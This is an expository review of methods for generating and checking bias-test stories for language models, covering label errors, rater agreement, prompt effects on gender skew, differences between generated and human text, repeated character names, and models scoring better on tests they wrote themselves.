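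The safest approach is to filter stories before adding any cue, or to discard every version of a story if one version fails. In the example above, both groups would then have the same 700 easy stories. The unbiased model would score 90% for both groups, and the biased model would score 90% for one and 81% for the other. The test would cover only easy stories, but the comparison would be fair. Builders should also publish the pass rate for each group.

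Jaipersaud and colleagues filtered their stories before inserting the personas, but they don't describe checking the stories again afterwards. Faults that the rewriting model introduced could therefore have remained in the experiment.

### When the answer key is wrong

A story can pass every filter and still not fit its assigned label. Such errors make a real gap look smaller if they are equally common for all groups, but they can create a false gap if they are more common for one group.

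Suppose the answer key is right for 90% of the characters in men's stories and 80% in women's, perhaps because the rewriting model changes more of a story when it adds a woman. The evaluated model judges 90% of characters correctly in both groups, and its mistakes are split equally between the two wrong labels. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, the model agrees with the key 81.5% of the time for men and 73% for women. The 8.5-point difference comes entirely from errors in the key. To find such a problem, people have to label a sample of the rewritten stories from each group.

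When a model's check disagrees with a label, either the label or the check may be wrong. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then rated 384 of them medium. The problems may have been too easy, but GPT-4o also rated most real hard problems as easy, so its ratings can't show whether they were.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model's answer matches the key:

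P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, more capable models agree with the key less often, which suggests the key is wrong.

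This method flagged 874 questions. A check using GPT-5.4 classified 81% of them as mislabelled or having no single right answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. It classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabelled. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's classifications, but Land and Bikel also examined flagged questions by hand. The most common cause of the problems was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer was correct. For example, a benchmark might insert an error into one of two answers and count the other as better, even if the other answer is worse in some other way. The assigned labels in ImPortPrompts come from such a rule.

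Wrong labels can also raise the wrong model's score. On items flagged as mislabelled, one reward model, which scores answers during training, matched the answer key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that it was trained on the benchmark data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

This method is risky in bias tests because models can share a bias. Suppose a story is correctly labeled as presenting a victim as powerful, but most models label victims as powerless, and the strongest models do so most consistently. The method would then flag the correct label as an error. A test builder who removed every flagged story would remove evidence of the shared bias, so people need to read the flagged stories first.

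The number of errors found also depends on how strict the check is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of these choices as wrong. At least two of three judge models agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on 38.

### When readers disagree

Human readers disagree too, and their rate of agreement can be misleading. Two people read a sample of questions from *BenchBench* and marked any with a fatal flaw. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions both had completed. But nearly all the questions were sound, so two people who rarely marked anything would have agreed on most of them anyway.

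Zheng and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The published figures imply that both readers marked one question and that only one of them marked another four, so they disagreed on 2.7% of the questions. If they had placed the same number of marks at random, they would have disagreed on about 4.0%, so alpha is 1 − 2.7/4.0, or about 0.32. When they rated ambiguity on a five-point scale, alpha was −0.88, so they disagreed far more than chance would predict. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the readers using the scale differently.

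The validity judgements in the study by Gill and colleagues had a similar problem. The participants considered 20 of 31 generated CondaQA questions valid and the author considered 24 valid, but only 15 questions were valid to both. Including the two that both rejected, they agreed on 17 questions, slightly fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance. The reported validity of 72.8% might have been quite different if someone else had judged the questions.

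Human checks are still worthwhile when a test's faults are serious enough to show despite disagreement between readers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes readers checking samples of Icelandic tests. Agreement between readers was questionable for a machine-translated version of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, but they found less than 10% of that sample valid. A set of generated questions that people had checked and corrected was much better, and disagreement between readers could not plausibly reverse that result.

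Stereotypes are harder to judge than exam questions. Hada and colleagues showed readers four statements at a time and asked which was the most and which the least biased against a gender, rather than asking whether each statement was biased. If a reader picks A as the most biased and D as the least, that gives five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. Each of the 1,000 statements appeared in eight sets. Its score was the share of times readers chose it as the most biased minus the share for the least biased.

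When the researchers randomly split the judgements in half and scored the statements separately from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.86, so this group would probably produce a similar ranking again. But all 20 readers were from India, worked at Microsoft Research there, and had at least an undergraduate degree, and 12 of them were men. Readers in another country, or with less education, might rank the statements differently.

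A reader's background also affects which identities they notice. Tamkin and colleagues asked raters which race most people would associate with the names in their study. The raters gave the intended answer for every white and Asian name, but for only 57.8% of the Black names, which included "Jada Williams" and "Naomi Green". They gave the intended gender for 39.4% of the non-binary names, which included "Ocean". Some of the names may have been poor signals of race, which could help explain the weak result for Black applicants in the name test. Raters who knew more people with such names might have recognised more of them.

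The same applies to stories that should contain no demographic cue. A reader who fasts every year would probably notice that Victim1 eats only after sunset, but someone who has never observed a religious fast might not. If two of three readers miss the detail, a majority vote records no leak, but the evaluated model may still detect it. It is safer to investigate any possible leak that even one reader notices. For judgements of stereotypes, builders should publish each reader's answers and some information about their background, because an average can hide a consistent disagreement between groups.

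## How do constraints change the bias found in the stories themselves?

When researchers examine the stories themselves for bias, a skew in what the model writes counts as a finding. That finding applies to the model under the prompt they used, because other instructions can shrink the skew or even reverse it.

### Adding traits to a children's story

For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt asked for one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. Some prompts set no other condition. The rest added one, two or six attributes from a list made up of 25 traits, such as "caring" and "reckless", and three kinds of ending.

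A program then counted the gendered words in each story, using a list of 14,255 names, pronouns and nouns:

gap = (male words − female words) / (male words + female words)

A story with only male words scores +1, and one with only female words scores −1. The table shows the average gap for each model.

| Model | No attributes | One | Two | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
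| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Without attributes, stories from four of the five models skewed strongly male. GPT-4o's gap of 0.43 means about 72% of the gendered words in an average story were male. Adding one attribute reduced the gap for all four models. Stories from the smallest DeepSeek model had a gap near zero without attributes and became more male with one, but they also got the lowest ratings for quality and for showing the requested trait, which makes the model's results harder to interpret.

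The gap was larger with six attributes than with two in every model. Masoudian and colleagues advise caution about this result because their 83,214 six-attribute stories cover the possible combinations thinly. Counting contradictory sets, 28 attributes can form more than 370,000 sets of six.

The drop from no attributes to one has another possible cause. Only the prompts with attributes included an instruction that the story should be about humans. Stories for toddlers often feature bears and rabbits, and if the models call most animals "he", that instruction alone would reduce the gap. The study has no control prompt with the instruction but no attributes.

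Comparisons between attributes avoid this problem because all of those prompts contain the sentence. Masoudian and colleagues classed 12 attributes as stereotypically female and 12 as stereotypically male, based on psychological research. GPT-4o's gap was 0.21 lower with one stereotypically female attribute than with no attributes, and 0.10 higher with one stereotypically male attribute, although the increase wasn't statistically significant. Four of the five models shifted in these directions.

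The sizes of the shifts are less certain. GPT-4o's two shifts partly cancel out, for an average fall of about 0.05, yet its overall gap fell by 0.15. The four attributes in neither class could account for the rest only if about two-thirds of the gendered words in their stories were female, which seems unlikely.

### Why another study found mostly women

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, found the opposite skew. They asked six models to write the opening of a story about a main character with a given occupation, including the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 100 occupations, and software inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 occupations and men in only five.

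Model choice can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used GPT-4o mini. In the children's stories without attributes, about 73% of its gendered words were male. In the occupation study, men made up less than 20% of its characters in the median occupation.

Models can still differ a lot under identical instructions. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the same story prompts in ten languages. In a summary of the results, they report that 60% of GPT-5.4's protagonists were women, while 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. Both models come from OpenAI, so a model's developer is a poor guide to which gender it gives protagonists by default.

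The different counting methods could explain part of the contrast. For the invented sentence "Elena Ruiz, a dentist, told the king that his son had lost his tooth," Chen's method would record a woman because it uses only the main character's name. The word count would give one female word and four male ones, a gap of +0.6. But the methods should usually agree when a story stays with one person, so counting could explain the whole contrast only if male side characters were very common in the children's stories.

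The prompts also differ in that one asks for a named adult with a job, while the other asks for a toddler's story and doesn't mention a main character. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately increased the number of women in response to older stereotypes. If they did so through training that focused on occupations, it might have little effect on a story about a child who loses a ball.

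The prompt therefore seems the most likely main cause, but these studies can't confirm it because the prompt and the counting method changed together. A researcher could separate the two by giving GPT-4o mini both prompts and scoring every story with both counting methods. Part of that comparison needs no new stories, because the word count would also work on Chen's openings.

Even within the occupation study, the conclusion depends on what the researcher measures. The models made most characters women, so a researcher looking only at averages would conclude that the stories contain too many women. But the models also ranked occupations from most female to most male much as people do, so a researcher looking at rankings would find conventional stereotypes. Chen and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from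 0.63 to 0.73 against people's ratings of how male each job seems, and from 0.55 to 0.66 against American employment figures.

### What friendly stories conceal

The tone of a prompt can also change the gender balance. In Masoudian and colleagues' stories where the attributes shared a tone, negative male-typed traits such as "tyrannical" raised the gap by 0.25 on average, while positive ones such as "leadership" lowered it by 0.10. A researcher testing a masculine trait would get opposite results depending on whether the trait was positive or negative.

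*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* used a basic two-character prompt that named two people and a place and asked for a realistic story. The characters nearly always cooperated, supported each other or settled their disagreements. The researchers suspected that this friendly tone hid differences between groups, so they wrote two more prompts. One asked for both good and bad experiences, and the other asked for difficulty, conflict or disappointment, and discouraged happy resolutions.

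A language model listed each character's main traits. The researchers counted a trait as an association if its distribution differed significantly between groups and it was more common for one group than for at least one other. The table shows the number of associations for some of the groups, all in stories by the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

| Group | Basic prompt | Good and bad | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
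| Women | 277 | 423 | 524 |
| Men | 167 | 251 | 329 |
| Asian characters | 684 | 651 | 674 |
| Black characters | 590 | 591 | 632 |
| White characters | 630 | 701 | 690 |
| Buddhist characters | 755 | 702 | 735 |

The number of associations nearly doubled for women and men. The paper describes the negative prompt as consistently producing the most associations, but Asian and Buddhist characters had slightly fewer with it than with the basic prompt.

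The content changed more uniformly. Under the negative prompt, words such as "frustrated" and "anxious" became prominent, particularly for women, and "struggles to communicate" appeared much more often for Asian characters. The prompt called for unhappy characters, so their presence isn't evidence of bias. The uneven distribution is more informative because each gender story put a man and a woman in the same situation.

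Each trait gets its own test at the 5% significance level, so a prompt that produces a wider range of traits is also likely to produce more chance associations. Some of the increase in the totals for women and men could therefore come from more varied stories rather than greater inequality between the characters.

The number of characters mattered too. In stories about law or policy, "determined" was among the strongest associations for a woman who appeared alone, while "nervous" was among the strongest for a woman who appeared with a man. A researcher who limits each story to one character, perhaps to make the stories easier to analyse, may therefore miss a stereotype that appears when men and women interact.

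### When one detail changes the rest of the story

Some constraints specify a person's identity and leave everything else to the model. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had three models write 5,531 bedtime stories from prompts such as "I am an Asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." They crossed the child's gender and the parent's role with nationality, ethnicity or religion, one at a time.

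Changing the child from a boy to a girl increased the number of attributes describing the protagonist's appearance by 55%. The parent's ethnicity also affected the setting, although the prompt didn't specify one. When the parent was Middle Eastern, 76% of the stories took place in a desert. When the parent was white, none did, and 74% had a magical setting.

Differences in setting make it hard to compare the protagonists. If children in the desert stories seem wiser, the model may associate wisdom with Middle Eastern children or with old tales set in deserts. A researcher could separate the two by requiring the same setting in every story. But the choice of a desert is part of the stereotype, so that constraint would remove some of the bias the study is meant to measure. It makes sense for a study of character traits, but not for one of how models portray other countries.

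Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, extended the design to eight languages and used every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parent roles and three descriptions of the child, which makes 2,916 prompts per language. Three models each wrote five stories per prompt, for a total of 349,920. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether religion has the same effect for Egyptian and Brazilian families, which the original couldn't. The published analysis mostly looks at one factor at a time, so that question is still open.

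The language of the prompt changed the results more for some models than for others. Qwen 3 8B showed similar gender patterns in most languages. Llama 3.1 8B's pattern in English had little in common with its patterns in several other languages, and was sometimes the opposite. Both models still used more words about caring and relationships in stories for girls in every language tested.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, showed almost no gender difference in its choice of traits, but Ouyang and colleagues don't consider this a sign of fairness. The model had a limited vocabulary and repeated generic plots, so it wrote much the same story for everyone. Only 49% of the outputs requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check. The researchers excluded the rest, so the Swahili results describe only the stories in which the models followed the language instruction.

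### The imagined writer

A prompt can also assign an identity to the writer. In *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) had small Llama and Mistral models write 25,920 film synopses in English and French. There is exactly one synopsis for each combination of model, randomness setting, language, genre, length, period, protagonist's gender, writer's gender, writer's nationality, and an optional adjective for the synopsis, such as "dark" or "fun".

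When told that it was a male scriptwriter, the model used more men's names and more words such as "deadly" and "underworld". When told that it was a female scriptwriter, it used more women's names and more words such as "mother". The design is balanced, so unequal numbers of requests for male and female protagonists can't explain the difference in names.

Escouflaire presents these results as preliminary and shows them as word clouds, without saying how large the differences are. They still matter for anyone who opens a prompt with "You are a novelist" to improve the writing, because the model may associate a gender with that phrase even though it doesn't specify one.

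### Asking for fairness

Researchers can also tell a model to avoid bias. Le Jeune and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters and one that prohibited stereotypical portrayals. The prohibition reduced the number of associations between demographic traits, including those that British raters considered harmful, while encouraging inclusion made little difference.

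The way they measured associations may help explain this. For each pair of traits, they calculated the lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

Suppose 4% of rich protagonists are Jewish, compared with 2% of all protagonists. The ratio of these figures, called the lift, is 2, the minimum for an association in this study. If an inclusive prompt doubles both figures, to 8% and 4%, Jewish protagonists become more common, but the lift is still 2, so the link between being Jewish and being rich is no weaker. With the standard prompt, 10 of the 23 models showed that link.

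The main experiment fixed one trait of the protagonist, such as a high income, and combined it with each of 36 situations, from playing chess to going to jail. Fixing only one trait makes some associations hard to interpret. In English stories, Christian protagonists had several negative associations, which Le Jeune and colleagues attribute to the models linking Christianity with working-class Latin Americans. Specifying both religion and region would test that explanation.

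The language of the prompt again had a large effect. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. For example, models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries, so a test in English would have missed this link.

The standard prompt also called for many details about the protagonist's background and suggested religion, politics and sexual orientation among the possible topics. This produces more demographic information, but it also leads the model to add details it might otherwise have left out. A person who asks only for a story about a rich golfer may get one that never mentions religion. The study can show that a model links wealth with being Jewish when it has to fill in a character's background, but not how often that link would appear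 if the prompt didn't request those details.

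## How does generated text differ from human text, and does the choice of generator matter?

Besides showing patterns in its characters' gender, a generator tends to reuse certain words, plots and names. These can change a bias score when researchers use its stories as input for another model.

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the ImPortPrompts stories with equal-sized samples from three older collections. People wrote the five-sentence stories in ROCStories and the longer stories in WritingPrompts, which come from Reddit. Language models wrote the stories in TinyStories, using words that small children know.

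The comparison uses several measures, including MTLD, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity. A program reads a text word by word and keeps dividing the number of different words so far by the total number of words so far. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words repeat. When it reaches a threshold, usually 0.72, the program ends that stretch of text and starts a new one, resetting both counts. MTLD is the average number of words in a stretch, so a 300-word story with five stretches scores 60.

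The other measure is similarity across topics. A program converts each story into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of two stories a and b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the stories have nothing in common. The score is the average over pairs of stories on different topics.

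| Collection | Writers | MTLD | Similarity across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImPortPrompts | Models | 67.39 | 0.49 |
| TinyStories | Models | 44.95 | 0.45 |
| WritingPrompts | People | 47.66 | 0.26 |
| ROCStories | People | 45.78 | 0.14 |

ImPortPrompts has the highest MTLD by a wide margin, but it scores about the same as WritingPrompts on two other measures of vocabulary. The MTLD for ROCStories is less reliable than the others because a five-sentence story is long enough for only about one of the stretches of text whose lengths MTLD averages.

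### Is similarity a strength?

Jaipersaud and colleagues list greater cross-topic similarity among the advantages of their dataset, ImPortPrompts. In their table, however, lower similarity means greater diversity, so by that standard ImPortPrompts is the least diverse of the four datasets.

Similarity between texts can help a controlled test. If horror stories and comedies share a style, a difference in accuracy between them is less likely to come from sentence length or vocabulary. But a test of demographic bias controls for such differences by putting different cues into the same story, which works just as well when the stories are very different from one another. Using varied stories also makes it possible to check whether an effect holds in more than one kind of situation.

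Similar stories also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose 2,000 stories are spread evenly over 50 titles, with m = 40 stories each, and the evaluated model's results on stories with the same title have a correlation of ρ = 0.05. The effective sample size is

2,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 2,000 / 2.95 ≈ 680.

Similarity between titles would lower it further. An analyst would have to estimate ρ from the results rather than from the cosine scores, since two stories may resemble each other in ways that don't affect the model's answers.

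The role labels probably cause some of the similarity, since "Protagonist1" appears in every story, whatever the topic. ImPortPrompts stories also share more word sequences with one another than stories in the other collections do, scoring 0.04 on a measure of this overlap, compared with 0.01 or 0.02. Replacing the labels with varied names and recalculating both scores would show how much the labels contribute.

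The labels also make the stories unlike ordinary fiction, where readers have to work out who the victim is. The label "Victim1" may lead a model to classify even a powerful character as powerless. The model would make that mistake for both men and women, so the test could miss a bias that the model would show with ordinary names. Labels such as "Person A" would not reveal the role, though they look just as artificial.

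### Richer vocabulary than people use

A high score on the measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) doesn't mean a text resembles human writing. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays from four ChatGPT models with essays by 240 people on the same question. The models scored higher on all six measures, which included text length, the evenness of word frequencies and the distance between repetitions. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from people. The human writers' scores didn't differ significantly by education or by whether English was their first language, so the models weren't simply writing like highly educated people.

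*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) found the same pattern in 18 more recent models. It collected up to ten answers from each model to each of 112 everyday tasks, such as writing an email to decline a discount. Text from all 18 models had a higher MTLD than the human reference texts in email, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Part of the gap may come from the type of writing, because the reference texts, which include messages from the energy company Enron and tweets, were not written in response to the same tasks.

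Roongta and colleagues considered low MTLD as a sign of repetitive writing but dropped it because of this result. MTLD measures repetition within a text, so it can't detect when a model opens ten emails the same way. The score for ImPortPrompts therefore doesn't contradict its high similarity across topics.

Removing a few notorious words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", won't make generated text look human either. In all four kinds of writing, the typical model used those two words no more often than people did. Em dashes were a much clearer sign of generated text. Model averages ranged from 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, and no human collection exceeded 0.041.

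Uniformly polished writing could hide a bias. Suppose a hiring model penalises plain or clumsy writing more when the applicant has a foreign name. If the generator writes every applicant a fluent cover letter, the test will miss this bias.

### Tidier plots

Stories by models also differ from human ones in what happens. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 human-written short stories. Gemini inferred a writing prompt from each, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote new stories from those prompts. Gemini then answered 304 questions about every story. The table shows some of the differences.

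| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |

A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, distinguished human from model stories with a score of 93.2% (macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight). In a test with 278 Gemini stories, editing out clichés and overwritten passages lowered the score only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

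The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, so the figures don't transfer directly to ImPortPrompts, whose much shorter stories have little room for a subplot. The tendencies could still affect its labels. A protagonist who resolves the plot through their own choices shows some control over events, which conflicts with an assigned label of low power. A narrator who explains everything may also be one reason generated tests are too easy.

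Bodily descriptions could have a different effect. If a generator gives women trembling hands and men clenched fists, the model being tested might judge the women less powerful because of the trembling. Russell and colleagues don't report whether the descriptions differ by gender, so a test builder would need to check.

The five models' stories resembled one another more than they resembled human-written stories, but there were also differences between models. Gemini tended to describe characters from the outside, so it may be a poor choice for stories that should not reveal appearance. GPT used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44–55% for the other sources, so a test with many such stories would partly measure how the tested model interprets rumours.

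Many generated plots also repeat one another. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model generated from one prompt. Whatever the country, the protagonist usually lived in or returned to a small town and settled a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Detailed specifications like those in ImPortPrompts should produce more variety because they set the genre, title and roles.

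Not every difference between generated and human fiction matters for a test. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) argues that generated text can be a useful simulation without being good literature, if it varies with the specified conditions as real texts do. By that standard, dull prose is a smaller problem than a narrow range of situations. A test in which nearly every protagonist returns to a small town gives little evidence of how a model judges a woman who runs a bank.

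### The same few names

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four current models simple requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary English books.

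The four models came from different organisations, so using several generators doesn't guarantee varied names. Their training data only partly explains the lack of variety. For one model, OLMo 3, the researchers could search the examples used to train it further after its initial training. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in those examples contained any of the 11 words.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured repetition as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

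SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts, the average across 20 models was 7.3%, about what a model would get by choosing evenly from 14 names.

That is a small sample of names for a bias test. If many of the women are called Elara, the result depends heavily on how the evaluated model responds to "Elara". The name is also so typical of generated fiction that the model may recognise the text as artificial. Instructions that specify a demographic group can make the problem worse. *The AI Fiction Paradox* cites an exploratory study by Brigham, which found that the same stereotypical names recurred across models in stories about Black experience.

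Banning common names doesn't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that models then repeated other names, and the share of names found in civil registers fell by more than half. An invented name is a poor demographic cue because nobody knows which group it should suggest.

One method has the model write a story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names. A program chooses a set, giving less weight to names that have already appeared often. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, the same as choosing evenly from 250 names. Bias researchers can use a simpler version, in which the program fills the placeholders from a list of real names whose associations people have already checked.

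### When the generator adds the stereotype

*Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of generator made a large difference to demographic content. The researchers had small Llama and Mistral models write four types of mental health record for each of 12,960 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of eight characteristics, including age, gender, ethnicity and diagnosis.

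One of the researchers, a professor of mental health nursing, read a sample. The structure and terminology were mostly realistic, but the details often weren't. Referral letters explained common antidepressants to specialists who would already know about them. Records meant for Britain's National Health Service reflected American practice, and some drug doses were above the recommended range. Llama also tended to be vague, for example writing "antipsychotics" without naming a drug.

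The two models differed in how much control they gave patients. Llama often had patients state their own intentions, as in "I will adhere to my medication regimen", while Mistral usually reserved such statements for the doctor. A researcher using these texts to study how powerful patients seem could get different results depending on the generator.

The difference was greater for drug use. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in records of White British patients and 1,189 times in those of Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean records because the prompts included a separate first-generation category, so the rate per record was about 24 times as high. Mistral's counts were 26 and 77, which made its rate about 1.5 times as high for Afro-Caribbean patients. The prompts were otherwise the same for each ethnicity.

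This is evidence of bias in Llama, but it becomes a confounder if researchers use the records to test another model. Suppose the tested model ignores ethnicity but recommends detention 20 percentage points more often when a record mentions marijuana. If each mention is in a different record, marijuana appears in 3.4% of Llama's Afro-Caribbean records and 0.1% of its White British ones. The tested model would then seem to recommend detention about 0.7 percentage points more often for Afro-Caribbean patients. With Mistral's records, this false gap would be close to zero.

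The 0.7-point gap for marijuana is small, but Llama's mentions of cocaine were also unequal, with 259 for White British patients and 1,857 for Afro-Caribbean ones. Both generators are small, older models, and current ones may do better. It is still safer to write each record once without an ethnicity and then have a program insert each ethnicity, so that any drug use appears in every version.

Including real examples in the prompt may make generated text more realistic. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on text from GPT-3.5 and tested them on real text. For recognising humour, the macro-F1 score was 97.0% after training on real text, 56.0% after training on text generated without examples, and 86.9% when the prompt included real examples. For classifying news topics, training on text generated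 without examples lowered the score by only six points compared with real text.

This evidence concerns training data, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. It still suggests that generated text is least reliable for subjective qualities, and a character's intellect or power is more like humour than a news topic. A generator that imitates real examples may also copy their stereotypes.

### Do models do better on their own tests?

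A generator can also affect a score by writing a test that suits itself. Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote or scored. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, define it as

bias(M) = M's rank on its own test − M's average rank on the other models' tests.

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test.

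Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table shows the average ranks.

| Author of the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
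| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550, compared with −0.261 for Gemini and −0.294 for GPT.

Xu and colleagues also had an independent program score the translations, to separate the effect of writing from that of scoring. Self-bias shrank to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT and −0.093 for Claude. Writing and scoring therefore both seem to contribute, and for Claude most of the advantage came from scoring its own work.

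The researchers attribute the part of self-bias that comes from writing the test texts to each model's repetitive writing, especially in languages it handles poorly. In Bemba and Aymara, all three models used a less varied vocabulary than people did, the reverse of the pattern in English. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated phrases excessively. A model can translate its own odd text better than its competitors can. Self-bias was smaller when the researchers kept only the 50 texts least similar to a model's other texts than when they kept the 50 most similar. This is another reason to treat the high similarity in ImPortPrompts as a weakness.

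Self-bias was generally much weaker when the models wrote in English, but it did not always disappear. In a separate test with open-ended chat questions, Xu and colleagues describe it as near zero for English and Korean. That description fits Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's figure was −0.205 in English, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found self-bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding, where answers are right or wrong. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on a test the model had generated and a human-made one. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the reference models averaged 60% on both mathematics tests, a model that scored 60% on the human-made test would, on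 average, score about 66% on its own.

Wrong answers in the key accounted for most of this advantage. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key may repeat it when taking the test, and its wrong answer then counts as correct. Yuan and colleagues estimate that such errors contributed 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of subject matter contributed 11–18%, and writing style only 9–15%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used the model o3-mini instead of human annotators to separate the causes.

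Combining tests from several generators reduced self-bias. With simple pooling and the team's corrections to each test, self-bias in mathematics was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Pooling can't remove a tendency that all the generators share, such as a preference for writing about Elias and his lighthouse.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's judgements of search results with people's. GPT-4 generally scored search systems higher than people did. On one of two quality measures, it also gave systems based on GPT models a small extra advantage, but on the other that advantage was not statistically significant. GPT-4 and people ranked the systems fairly similarly, so the order was more trustworthy than the absolute scores. The study used only 82 queries, 18 of them from GPT-4.

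### From task scores to bias scores

These studies measured how well systems translate, answer questions or search. None measured whether a model treats demographic groups differently on a test it wrote, so we can only infer any effect on bias scores.

If a model's accuracy is five points higher on its own stories for both men and women, the gap between them stays the same. But familiarity with its own writing can also shrink the gap. Suppose a model labels 80% of men and 70% of women correctly in another model's stories, and makes half as many errors on its own. Its accuracy rises to 90% for men and 85% for women, so the gap falls from ten points to five. A developer who tested the model on stories it had written would then report too little bias.

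The opposite could happen if a model writes about powerful men in a familiar way but about powerful women in unusual ways. Its advantage would then be larger for men, widening the gap. Without a direct test, nobody can tell which effect is more common.

Such a test needs at least two models, A and B, with each writing stories and each labelling both sets. If g(A, B) is the gap between men and women when A labels B's stories, the effect of using one's own stories is

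½ × [(g(A, A) − g(A, B)) + (g(B, B) − g(B, A))].

This averages the change for the two models, so a general difference between the two sets of stories cancels out. If all the gaps have the same sign, a negative result would mean models look less biased on their own stories.

### Who wrote and who judged in ImPortPrompts?

Jaipersaud and colleagues had Gemini label the characters to guard against self-bias, since GPT and Claude models had written the stories. The reported drop in accuracy for women comes from the direct method, in which no other model takes part in the labelling, so self-bias is not an obvious explanation for it.

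The safeguard is less clear for the word-list method, because the paper's main text says Gemini writes the lists and GPT-4 chooses the labels, while the appendix says GPT writes the lists and Gemini chooses the labels.

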